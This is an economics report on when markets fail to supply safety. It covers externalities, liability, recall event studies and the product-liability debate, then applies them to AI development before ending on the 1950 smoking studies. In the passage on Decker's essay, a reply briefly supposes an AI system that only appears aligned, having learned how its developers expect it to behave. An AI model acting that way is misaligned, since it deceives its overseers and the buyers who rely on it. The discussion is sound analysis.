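# When Markets Fail to Supply Safety: Tobacco, Asbestos, Pollution and Advanced AI

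## What it means for a market to supply safety

Market-supplied safety is the protection that companies provide because buyers, workers, insurers or investors reward it, with no law requiring it. Much everyday safety comes about this way. A knife maker fits a non-slip handle because cooks who cut themselves will buy another brand next time. A builder puts up solid scaffolding partly because roofers ask for higher wages to work on flimsy scaffolding. Yet companies also profited for decades from cigarettes, asbestos insulation and leaded petrol while those products injured and killed people on an enormous scale.

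The economics of accidents and pollution explains much of the difference. A company compares the cost of a precaution with its own return, which can be far smaller than the harm the precaution prevents. A legislator or insurer judging whether a market will protect people from a new hazard is trying to estimate that gap. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest product to pose this problem, and the tools for analyzing it come from studies of smoky chimneys, straying cattle and road accidents.

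### Why sellers add precautions unprompted

An insulated door handle adds $5 to the cost of making a wood stove and spares the average owner $12 worth of burns from bare metal, counting pain, medical bills and lost work. A buyer who understands this will pay up to $12 extra for the insulated handle. The manufacturer can charge $8 more, keep $3 as profit and still leave the buyer $4 better off. A rival that sticks with bare metal saves only $5 per stove, but must sell its stove for $12 less than the safer one to win the same customer.

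Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey of the economics of the subject, sets out the general argument with the idea of a "full price": what the buyer pays in the shop plus the injuries the buyer should expect. Let p be the cost of making the basic product, s the spending on safety, r(s) the chance of an injury at that level of spending, and L the loss if the injury happens. The full price is then

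P = p + s + r(s)L

Informed buyers compare products by P, the price plus the expected cost of injury, rather than by price alone. Competing sellers therefore choose the level of safety spending, s, that minimizes P, adding safety until the last dollar spent on it saves one dollar of expected injury. Even a monopolist with informed customers does best by selling a safe product at a high price, because each dollar it cuts from safety lowers what buyers will pay by more than a dollar.

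The efficient level of safety is the point at which one more unit of precaution would cost as much as the harm it prevents. This is seldom the safest level possible. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100 and becomes less likely as the person who might cause it takes more care.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Harm prevented by this step |
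|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | – |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 2 |

Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected accident losses by 5. Taking still more care costs another 3 but reduces them by only 2, so moderate care is efficient, even though it leaves a 10% chance of an accident. This standard of efficiency is narrow because Shavell leaves out fairness and the distribution of losses for convenience, though he accepts that people care about both.

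This assumes that buyers know the risk. When they do not, Geistfeld replaces the true injury cost in the full price with the buyer's estimate of it, and the seller spends on safety until the last dollar lowers that estimate by a dollar. Buyers who exaggerate a danger will therefore get more safety than is efficient. If buyers cannot tell a safe stove from a dangerous one, they will pay the same for both, so no manufacturer has a reason to bear the cost of the safe one. Experience corrects the mistake slowly, because even if a defect doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, nearly every owner of either version will report that nothing went wrong. Geistfeld adds that even a well-informed buyer will undervalue safety if a health insurer pays for the injury and charges no extra premium to people who own dangerous products.

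### Harm that falls outside the sale

A hot handle burns the household that bought the stove, but the smoke drifts next door. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a sale that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The neighbour is an outsider, someone whom a product harms although that person never bought it, sold it or chose to use it. (Lawyers say "third party".)

The classic treatment is Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which describes a gap between what an investment yields to the investor and what it yields to society. In one example, a landowner preserves game and rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm. In another, factory smoke leaves a town with extra bills for laundry, cleaning and artificial light, which the factory does not pay. Pigou argued that the factory owner and the customers cannot fix this by changing the terms between them, because the people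 harmed have no contract with the owner. The state can fix it by taxing harmful activities or subsidising helpful ones. Pigou's examples included the British petrol duty, which made motorists contribute to the upkeep of the roads they wore out.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that people can sometimes settle these conflicts between themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray into a farmer's field, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs the rancher $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping the third steer. Either way, the rancher has the same reason to take the $3 into account, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase also rejected treating one side as the wrongdoer. Silencing a confectioner's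 machinery to protect the doctor next door harms the confectioner, so he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

As Coase said, the argument holds only when bargaining costs little. The parties have to find one another, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A farmer and a neighbouring rancher can do this, but ten thousand people downwind of a chimney cannot, and each of them would do better by letting the others pay. Coase thought direct regulation might well be an improvement when smoke affects a great many people. But regulation also has costs, and officials make mistakes and give way to political pressure. Coase expected that doing nothing would quite often be the least costly course.

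The temptation to let others pay also makes public goods scarce. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so a seller has trouble charging for it and supplies too little. Pigou borrowed the example of a lighthouse, which guides ships that nobody can conveniently charge a toll, and added the lamp at a private front door, which also lights the street. He gave the most weight to scientific research, where much of the reward soon passes from the discoverer to the general public. Knowledge about how to make a product safer can spread in the same way. If one stove company pays for tests, every stove company can learn from them. Collective harms present the same problem in reverse, because they are spread over so many people that nobody gains enough to justify preventing them alone.

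### Making the seller pay

Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm that its accounts would otherwise leave out. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist pays for the bicycle and the broken arm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main forms. Under the negligence rule, which is much more common, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court's standard. One way to set that standard is the Hand formula, which, as Harvard's *legal theory* guide explains, chooses the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Under strict liability, which courts apply mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, the injurer pays even if they took all reasonable care.

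In the table of care levels, a company that endangers only strangers, and never has to compensate them, considers only the cost of care in the second column (0, 3, 6), so it takes no care. Under strict liability it bears the total cost (15, 13, 14) and chooses moderate care. A negligence rule that requires moderate care leads to the same choice, but Shavell points out that a company that meets the standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

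Liability is weaker than this in practice. Shavell notes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that the incentive fades when victims may never sue or when the injurer could not pay in full. Limited liability is one cause of the second problem, because a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. If a demolition company whose only asset is a $50,000 digger knocks down the wrong house, worth $400,000, the owner loses the digger but no personal assets, and the householder is left with $350,000 in uncompensated losses. An injurer that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof, and it is not deterred by the part it cannot pay.

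### A formula for the private return to safety

The private return to safety is what a company itself gains from a precaution, through sales and damages it avoids paying. One line of arithmetic can combine the ideas above. It is this report's own simplification, useful for keeping track of the quantities involved, and the closest published concept is Geistfeld's full price.

private return = H × [b·q·(1−λ) + λ·δ]

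- H is the harm that the precaution prevents, in dollars per unit sold.
- b is the share of that harm that falls on the buyer through the buyer's own purchase.
- q is the part of the buyer's share that the buyer perceives when deciding.
- λ (lambda) is the share of the harm for which the seller will have to pay damages.
- δ (delta) is the present value of a dollar that the seller pays when the claim arrives.

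The term b·q·(1−λ) stands for sales. Buyers pay for protection against harm that they expect to suffer and can see coming. They have no reason to pay for protection against the part that a court will compensate, so the formula multiplies by 1−λ. The term λ·δ stands for damages avoided. A company that cares only about profit takes the precaution if the private return is at least as large as the cost.

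For the insulated handle, all the harm falls on buyers who see it and the manufacturer pays no damages. So b and q are both 1, λ is 0, and the return is the full $12. The handle costs $5, so the company fits it.

Now suppose the same company considers a smoke filter that also costs $5 a stove and prevents $12 of harm, in this case from lung disease. A third of that harm would fall on the household that owns the stove and the rest on its neighbours, so b = 1/3. (This share excludes harm from other people's stoves, which the household's own filter wouldn't reduce.) Buyers perceive half of the danger to themselves, so q = 0.5. Courts will make the manufacturer pay for a quarter of the harm, so λ = 0.25. The claims arrive about nineteen years after the sale. At 5% interest, a dollar due then is worth about 40 cents now, so δ = 0.4.

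12 × [(1/3 × 0.5 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.4)] = 12 × [0.125 + 0.1] = 2.70

The filter would cost $5 per stove and prevent $12 of harm, a net gain to society of $7. But the company would get back only $2.70 of that cost, $1.50 through sales and $1.20 through avoided damages. It would lose $2.30 on every filter, so it leaves the filter out.

Changing the terms one at a time gives a result that is easy to miss from the formula itself.

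| Change to the filter example | Private return | Does the company fit a $5 filter? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2.70 | No |
| Buyers see the whole danger to themselves (q = 1) | $4.20 | No |
| Claims arrive at once (δ = 1) | $4.50 | No |
| The seller pays for all the harm, nineteen years late (λ = 1) | $4.80 | No |
| Buyers see the whole danger and claims arrive at once | $6.00 | Yes |
| The seller pays for all the harm at once | $12.00 | Yes |

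A perfect warning label would not sell this filter, because the household's own uncompensated share of the harm is worth only $3. Full liability would not sell it either if payment came two decades late. When several terms are low, raising only one may have no visible effect.

There are some reasons to doubt these numbers. The example counts an injury nineteen years away as heavily as an injury today, but discounts the money the company will pay for it. Discounting the injuries at 5% as well would reduce the $12 to about $4.80, and the filter would no longer be worth its cost. How heavily to count future illness is partly a moral question, which the formula cannot settle. The factor 1−λ also oversimplifies how buyers behave. Applied to the stove handle, it implies that full but very late compensation would cut the return from $12 to $4.80, which would make sense only if buyers stopped caring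 about burns once they could sue for them. The formula also omits wages, investors, insurance premiums and the damage that one scandal does to a company's other products.

It also assumes that the seller deals directly with the person at risk, but many products pass through other businesses first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a chain in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. An agency might use the model to answer customers, and suffer when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates do not reflect the full value of a safer model to the agencies. Tsoy considers only everyday errors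 of this sort and excludes catastrophes.

### The question about AI

Whether markets will make AI safe depends on the values of the formula's terms for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accepted that markets generally reward safe products, but expected companies to underinvest in safety where buyers lack information or where the harm reaches people who never bought anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In the formula, this means a low b, a low δ and a low λ. Their example is an AI system that makes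 sexual images of real people without consent, which harms the people depicted. They also consider it unclear whether liability law can cope, since developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. The works they cite for the general claim deal with pollution, tobacco and corporate short-termism, so its extension to AI is an inference from other industries, and it remains unclear how well that inference holds and for which AI harms. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and pointed out that a developer that releases risky models could lose its users' trust.

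### Four checks

Each part of the calculation corresponds to something a person can investigate for a particular product, usually without putting an exact number on it.

- Can buyers see the danger? This is q. The evidence lies in what a customer could have learned before paying, and in whether ordinary use would ever reveal the fault.
- Does the claim arrive while the seller can pay? This fixes λ and δ together. A long delay makes the payment cheaper for the seller, gives witnesses and records time to disappear, and gives the company time to fail.
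- Who bears the harm? This is b. If most of it lands on outsiders, informing the buyers will do little, and if it spreads over thousands of people, they will struggle to bargain with the company or sue it.
- Does the precaution make the product less useful to its buyer? This belongs on the cost side. If the smoke filter makes the stove harder to light, and buyers would pay $4 less for it as a result, the filter costs the company $9 and not $5. Even buyers who understood the danger perfectly might then resist it, and a rival could win them over by leaving it out.

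## Measuring the safety that buyers already pay for

The ideal way to measure how much safety a market supplies on its own would be to compare two identical countries, one with safety laws and lawsuits and one without. Economists instead rely on indirect evidence, such as a share price that drops after a recall, a car that sells for more because it does well in crashes, or a safety feature that companies fitted before anyone required it. This evidence shows that market pressure exists, but it is much harder to tell how strong that pressure would be without the law, because almost every product with good data is also regulated.

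### What share prices reveal

Suppose an airline worth $2 billion has a fatal crash, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the whole market falls 1%. If the shares usually move in step with the market, the crash accounts for the other five percentage points, a loss of $100 million. Economists call this calculation an event study. Air crashes suit the method because the news breaks at a known hour and everyone knows whose aircraft it was.

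The $100 million loss reflects investors' expectations of lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and tougher inspections, as well as of travellers switching to other airlines. If the first three account for $60 million, the travellers' reaction accounts for only $40 million. The loss may also be much smaller than the harm. If the crash killed 150 people and each death is valued at $10 million, the harm is $1.5 billion, fifteen times what the shareholders lost. A fall in the share price can therefore be statistically significant but too small to make the airline take enough care.

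Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to recalls, including a sample of 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They estimated that a company's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. On that estimate, a recall costing $10 million in parts and labour would reduce the company's value by $120 million, and much of the difference could be lost reputation. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) challenged the result in a re-examination under the same title. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which covers a much larger sample of 1,460 recalls that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014, supports at least the direction of the effect. It reports statistically significant falls in the sellers' shares around the announcement. Rival companies' shares rose briefly, which customers switching brands could explain,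 since repair bills alone would not benefit rivals.

A heavy loss deters managers only if they think it likely enough. If leaving out a part saves a carmaker $20 million, and a recall would cost its shareholders $100 million, a manager who sees a 10% chance of discovery expects to lose $10 million and leaves the part out. An event study covers only faults that came to light, so it cannot show how often managers make this choice.

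Jovanovic (2021), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, tried to estimate from share prices how much safety they induce. In the model, a company that builds a good reputation has more to lose from a recall, so it works harder to avoid one. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, but that welfare reaches only 26% of the best achievable level. A tax on recalls, combined with a steady subsidy to firms, would close the gap. These figures depend more on the model's assumptions than an event study's results do, but they show how reputation can be valuable to a company and still leave most of the available benefit unrealised.

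### What sales and prices reveal

Buyers can react very strongly to reports that a product is dangerous, as examples in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) show. After contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol killed seven people in 1982, its market share fell from 35% to 5%. It recovered to 24% after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away many coupons. The juice company Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996, when bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

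The Audi case also shows that buyers punish a company for what they believe happened, even if they are wrong. A US government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Bottled water sells for hundreds of times the price of tap water partly because people think it is purer, and that belief may be exaggerated too. The full-price argument still applies in such cases, but buyers are using a mistaken estimate of the risk.

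For cars, the best test would follow the same models before and after crash ratings come out. If buyers care about safety but had lacked this information, the badly rated models should lose sales or need discounts, while the well-rated ones gain. The comparison has to end before manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, and it has to exclude the effects of any new safety standard that applies to every car. Otherwise, a fall in deaths after the ratings came out could be due to safer designs, the new standard or better choices by buyers.

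The price evidence fits the idea that information matters. Volvo has been able to charge one of the largest premiums of any carmaker, apparently because its cars did well in crash tests and had safety features that others lacked. In a 2006 survey of 500 consumers, 70% said they would pay extra for safety technology, although they didn't have to spend any money to say so. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and rollovers, provides better evidence. Many American cars had it before it became compulsory in 2012, and reporting at the time attributed this to consumer demand. However, manufacturers may also have installed it early because they knew the requirement was coming.

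These examples all concern harms that people could notice and trace to a brand. Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect buyers to respond much less, or not at all, when injuries are rare, hard to attribute, concealed or many years away. The examples are also well-known cases in which sales collapsed, so they leave out dangerous products whose sales never fell.

### How much does the law add?

If courts suddenly make manufacturers pay far more for injuries and products get no safer, perhaps the market and regulators had already led manufacturers to take most of the worthwhile precautions. This is the central argument of *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, which concerns liability to a company's own customers.

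On this view, such liability is worth having only for the safety it adds to what buyers and regulators already obtain. It should add least for widely sold goods, because journalists and officials watch a popular car more closely than a space heater made in small numbers by a local workshop, and because a big manufacturer has more sales to lose. This benefit has to be weighed against the two sides' combined legal costs, which average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches an injured customer.

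The evidence comes from studies of three products. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin each studied small aircraft, John Graham cars, and Richard Manning the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. American product litigation grew enormously in the 1970s and 1980s, so these researchers could look for a matching improvement in safety.

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
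|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate fell more slowly in 1970–89 than in 1950–69 |
| Cars | Lawsuits over car defects increased between 1950 and 1988 | No statistically detectable effect on the death rate |
| Childhood vaccine | Lawsuits averaged 2 a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

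Graham also examined five car-safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Liability sometimes contributed to or sped up their response, but Graham did not find it necessary in any of the five cases.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this was far too little evidence to doubt a whole body of law. They called the sales collapses anecdotes and pointed out that the Tylenol deaths resulted from criminal tampering with the capsules. They also noted that buyers abandon a dangerous product only after they learn of the danger, a delay that the examples obscure. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. A lawsuit may also uncover the facts that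 frighten customers away, so a market without lawsuits might react less than the one we observe.

Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging objection is that these studies test only the step from an older liability rule to a newer one. Before the 1960s, injured customers could already sue a careless manufacturer, and the newer law let them sue over a defective product without proving carelessness. In Goldberg and Zipursky's view, the studies therefore provide no evidence about a world in which manufacturers owe their customers no damages at all. They also considered aircraft and vaccines poor stand-ins for toasters and power tools. A plane's basic function is to stay in the air, so its maker would work hard to prevent crashes with or without the courts.

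In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold goods. They had argued only that for many of these goods, its costs probably exceed its benefits. They complained that their critics had quoted Graham's favourable remarks about liability but left out the statistical result. They also reasoned that if liability for carelessness had led companies to take precautions, the move to liability for defects should have led them to take more. Accident rates should then have fallen faster, but they did not.

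This last argument is weaker than it looks. Goldberg and Zipursky cite many legal scholars who argue that courts judge a "defect" much as they judge carelessness when the case involves a faulty design or a missing warning. If so, a company that already met the older carelessness standard had little to change when the newer defect standard arrived. The studies would then find no change even if the older standard had been preventing thousands of injuries.

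A bigger difficulty in measuring what a market does unaided, and one the two sides hardly dispute, is that aircraft, cars and vaccines are among the most heavily regulated goods in the United States. According to one statistical study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, car-safety regulation saved as many as 9,200 lives in the late 1970s. Their evidence that courts add little therefore comes from markets where buyers and regulators act together, and it includes no separate figure for buyers. They also limit their argument to customers. They consider the case for liability to outsiders considerably stronger, because outsiders such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill cannot punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere.

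### When less liability meant fewer accidents

A 1994 change in American aviation law allows a cleaner test. By the early 1990s, makers of small aircraft were being sued over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended their liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this cut-off to compare accidents with and without the maker's liability. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok reported that the end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a 13.6% lower probability of an accident.

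Better engineering cannot explain the drop, because a manufacturer could not redesign a plane it had sold in 1970. Owners and pilots, however, could still reduce the risk. Once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay after a crash, they and their families would bear more of the loss, which gave them more reason to avoid it. Economists use the term moral hazard for the opposite effect, in which people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. After the Act, owners retired older aircraft, and pilots made fewer night flights, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, the kind a pilot can do most to prevent, fell notably.

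The result shows that moving costs onto users can improve safety when users control much of the risk. It is weaker evidence about the design of new aircraft. Manufacturers are still liable for a new plane's first 18 years, and at 5% interest, a dollar of damages due after that is worth less than 42 cents on the day of the sale. The Act therefore removed only the most distant and least valuable part of the incentive to design well. The pilots in the study also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because they were risking their own lives.

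### Will buyers demand safe AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the optimistic side of this evidence to AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that companies will keep people in control of AI systems mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." For example, a business that lets an unreliable program handle its orders will ship the wrong goods and lose customers. They still want regulation where market forces are not enough, and they leave military AI out of the argument.

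Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, moved more aggressively, did worse on safety and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety caused these differences in success. Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, fits this pattern less well, since it was facing lawsuits and official scrutiny but had not yet clearly suffered commercially.

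The example supports a link between safety and profit, but that link depended on a regulator. By the essay's own account, Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. To credit buyers, one would want evidence that passengers left Cruise for Waymo before the regulator acted, or that investors withdrew for reasons unrelated to the licence. Robotaxis also endanger pedestrians and cyclists, who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere. The case does show that light regulation can have a large effect when officials can revoke a company's permission to operate. The essay describes that threat as an ever-present check on the whole industry.

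In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety extremely common, and list American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Customers and workers could not easily judge the danger, and companies could leave others to bear the cost of the harm. These races ended, they write, once regulation made companies bear that cost themselves. They describe social media as a more recent failure, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so the company's reputation suffers little. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the prediction that safety makes business sense depends heavily on the use.

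Decker makes another version of the optimistic case in *AI Alignment is the Default*, arguing that alignment, meaning getting an AI system to do what people want, is part of making it capable. A model that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and developers will fix its faults one by one, much as engineers learned to inspect aircraft engines for metal fatigue. If so, the precaution makes the product more useful and buyers will pay for it. A reader replied that training cannot easily distinguish a system that has adopted the intended goals from one that has learned how its developers expect it to behave. Buyers would have the same trouble. The market argument works for faults they can notice, such as broken code or a wrong booking, but Decker gives no reason why they would pay to remove a fault that neither they nor the developer can see.

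### When an unsafe technology puts off its own users

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has made a more general argument for optimism. People would stop flying if the risk outweighed the benefit, so those who do fly are on average better off despite the occasional crash. An unsafe technology is therefore unlikely to make the world much worse as long as its accidents happen mainly to its users. People can stay off a bridge that might collapse, but a virus that might escape from a laboratory threatens millions of people who had no part in the decision to study it.

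Garfinkel adds that the worse a technology's accidents get, the less reason anyone has to use it, and that everyone has some reason to fix it. So even the harm that accidents do to outsiders should shrink with time, unless a catastrophe comes first. He worries more about technologies that harm outsiders while working as intended.

On this account, accidents do lasting damage only if the technology gives each user a large benefit at little personal risk, endangers many other people, and becomes safer only slowly. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting these conditions. Governments value them enough to accept unusual dangers, and keeping them ready for use makes an accident more likely. In 1968 an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, a Danish territory. There was no nuclear explosion, but Denmark had been exposed to a danger it had little power to reduce. Competition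 can also lead companies to accept danger in less destructive products, if they expect to lose their market by waiting for a safer version.

The argument also holds only if users know the risk. People who wrongly believe a product is safe will keep buying it, and they will not be better off on average. In terms of the private-return formula, Garfinkel's reassurance holds when both b and q are high.

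### A model of AI companies that pay for their own mistakes

Tsoy's model shows what a market might do when errors really do cost the companies that use AI. The travel agencies of the earlier example, and the provider whose language model they share, make their decisions in four stages:

1. The provider of the language model decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
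3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do for itself.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Safety enters through the agency's cost per unit sold:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for imperfect training (a different b from the one in the private-return formula). The agency's own safety data is k and the provider's is n. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how the provider's general data suits an agency's particular business less well than the agency's own. The exponent β sets how quickly extra data reduces accidents. Suppose a is $10, b is $8 and β is one half. Each quadrupling of the combined effective safety data then halves the remaining penalty, so the cost falls from $18 with 1 unit to $14 with 4 units and $12 with 16.

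An agency that lowers its costs this way can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, and this difference pushes spending up. In Tsoy's formulas, five agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) each value a cost reduction 2.3 times as highly as an owner of the whole industry would. With β at one half, they end up with about 1.8 times as much effective safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

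The provider has the opposite problem, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription, the provider captures half of the gains, and ρ is one half. Then, as long as the agencies also train for themselves, the provider does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry.

In that situation, though, the provider's neglect does not make the chatbots less safe. Each agency adds its own training until it reaches the level of safety it wanted anyway, which duplicates work and raises costs. The provider affects the final level of safety only when it has done so much that the agencies add nothing.

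"Too much" safety here means too much for the industry's profits. The penalty b includes only the losses an agency itself suffers through its reputation or fines, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm to customers. If a bad answer costs the customer $500 and the agency $50, competing agencies could spend more on safety than is good for their joint profits and still far less than their customers would want. Because b includes fines, the model also doesn't separate the effect of the market from that of the law. It assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful.

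The equation also applies only to everyday errors, not catastrophes, and Tsoy limits the model to such errors. They are frequent and small enough to decline smoothly as training data accumulates, and an agency can survive and learn from them.

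## Checking whether buyers can see the danger: cigarettes

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model learn from their errors because a customer with a wrong booking complains within days. Smokers get no such signal, because lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette, most smokers never get it, and those who do cannot tell whether another brand would have spared them. Yet most of the harm from smoking falls on the buyer, so companies would have had a strong reason to reduce it if smokers could have recognised a safer product.

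### How hidden quality drives out better goods

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of second-hand cars to explain how good products can disappear when buyers cannot identify them. Suppose the cars in a town are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. Every car would sell if buyers could judge its quality. But when they can't, and the going price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, and the average car on sale is worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

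Real markets seldom collapse completely. Akerlof also described a milder problem, in which buyers judge each product by the average quality of its kind. A seller who improves one product raises that average slightly and shares the reward with every competitor.

The owner of a used car at least discovers its faults by driving it. Economists call something a credence good if buyers have trouble judging its quality even afterwards. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, such as car repair, a motorist can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts. In the second, such as tuna sold as dolphin-friendly, the buyer never finds out whether the label was true. The relative safety of a cigarette brand is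 closer to the second kind.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the car-repair version on 936 people. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. When the rules allowed it, sellers often gave the cheap treatment to buyers who needed the expensive one. Letting buyers choose among competing sellers lowered prices and increased trade but did not make the results more efficient. Letting them recognise sellers who had served them before made little difference. Liability helped a great deal, but in this experiment it meant that sellers could not provide inadequate treatment, which is a much stronger constraint than a lawsuit that might arrive thirty years later.

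### What buyers have to believe

Sellers respond to the danger that buyers perceive, as Geistfeld's full price implies. The economist Michael Spence worked out the consequence in 1977. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) summarises his finding that when buyers misjudge safety, a competitive market without liability provides the wrong level of care, and that strict liability corrects this.

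But even buyers who exaggerate a danger may get no extra safety. Suppose a new design adds 10 cents to the cost of a pack of cigarettes and reduces the expected harm to the smoker from $4 to $3.

| What smokers believe | Harm they expect from an ordinary pack | Harm they expect from the new pack | Extra they will pay | Does the company adopt the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | Yes |
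| Cigarettes are nearly harmless | $0.50 | $0.50 | Nothing | No |
| All cigarettes are equally deadly | $8.00 | $8.00 | Nothing | No |

Smokers who think every cigarette is deadly will smoke less, but they give a company no more reason to improve its product than smokers who think cigarettes are harmless. In the private-return formula, q therefore has to measure how much of the *improvement* buyers recognise, not how much they fear the product in general.

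Now suppose that a white tip costs 2 cents, removes none of the harm, and convinces smokers that it halves the danger. They will pay up to $2 extra for it, twice what they would pay for the design that works. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extended Spence's model to cover this kind of persuasion. They found that misleading advertising about reliability was a likely result of competition, and that informative advertising generally was not. A company whose customers overrate its product would have to spend money to correct them and then lower its price. If it spends the money on misleading them further, it can charge more. A monopolist has the same incentive. The model leaves out reputation and laws against deceptive advertising, which Scheffman and Appelbaum accepted would restrain some sellers.

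### What scientists knew in 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. To look for a cause, Doll and Hill had interviewers ask 709 lung-cancer patients in 20 London hospitals about their smoking (*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, 1950). For each patient, they also questioned someone of the same sex and similar age who was in hospital without cancer, usually in the same hospital. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

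These figures also show why the danger was so hard to notice in daily life. Of the men with lung cancer, 99.7% had smoked, but so had 95.8% of the others. The difference becomes obvious only when one compares the odds. There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer, compared with about 23 among the others. Dividing these numbers gives a relative risk of about 14, and *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) gives the same figure for the study.

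Wynder and Graham's *Tobacco smoking as a possible etiologic factor in bronchiogenic carcinoma* (1950) found the same pattern in the United States. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. Just over half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others. Thun puts the study's relative risk at nearly 7 and considers both results too large to dismiss as bias.

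Many doctors dismissed them anyway. Thun says this was partly because the method was unfamiliar and partly because most doctors smoked. Doll and Hill also smoked, and had expected road tar or exhaust fumes to be the cause of lung cancer. Graham, a heavy smoker, quit in 1951 and died of lung cancer six years later.

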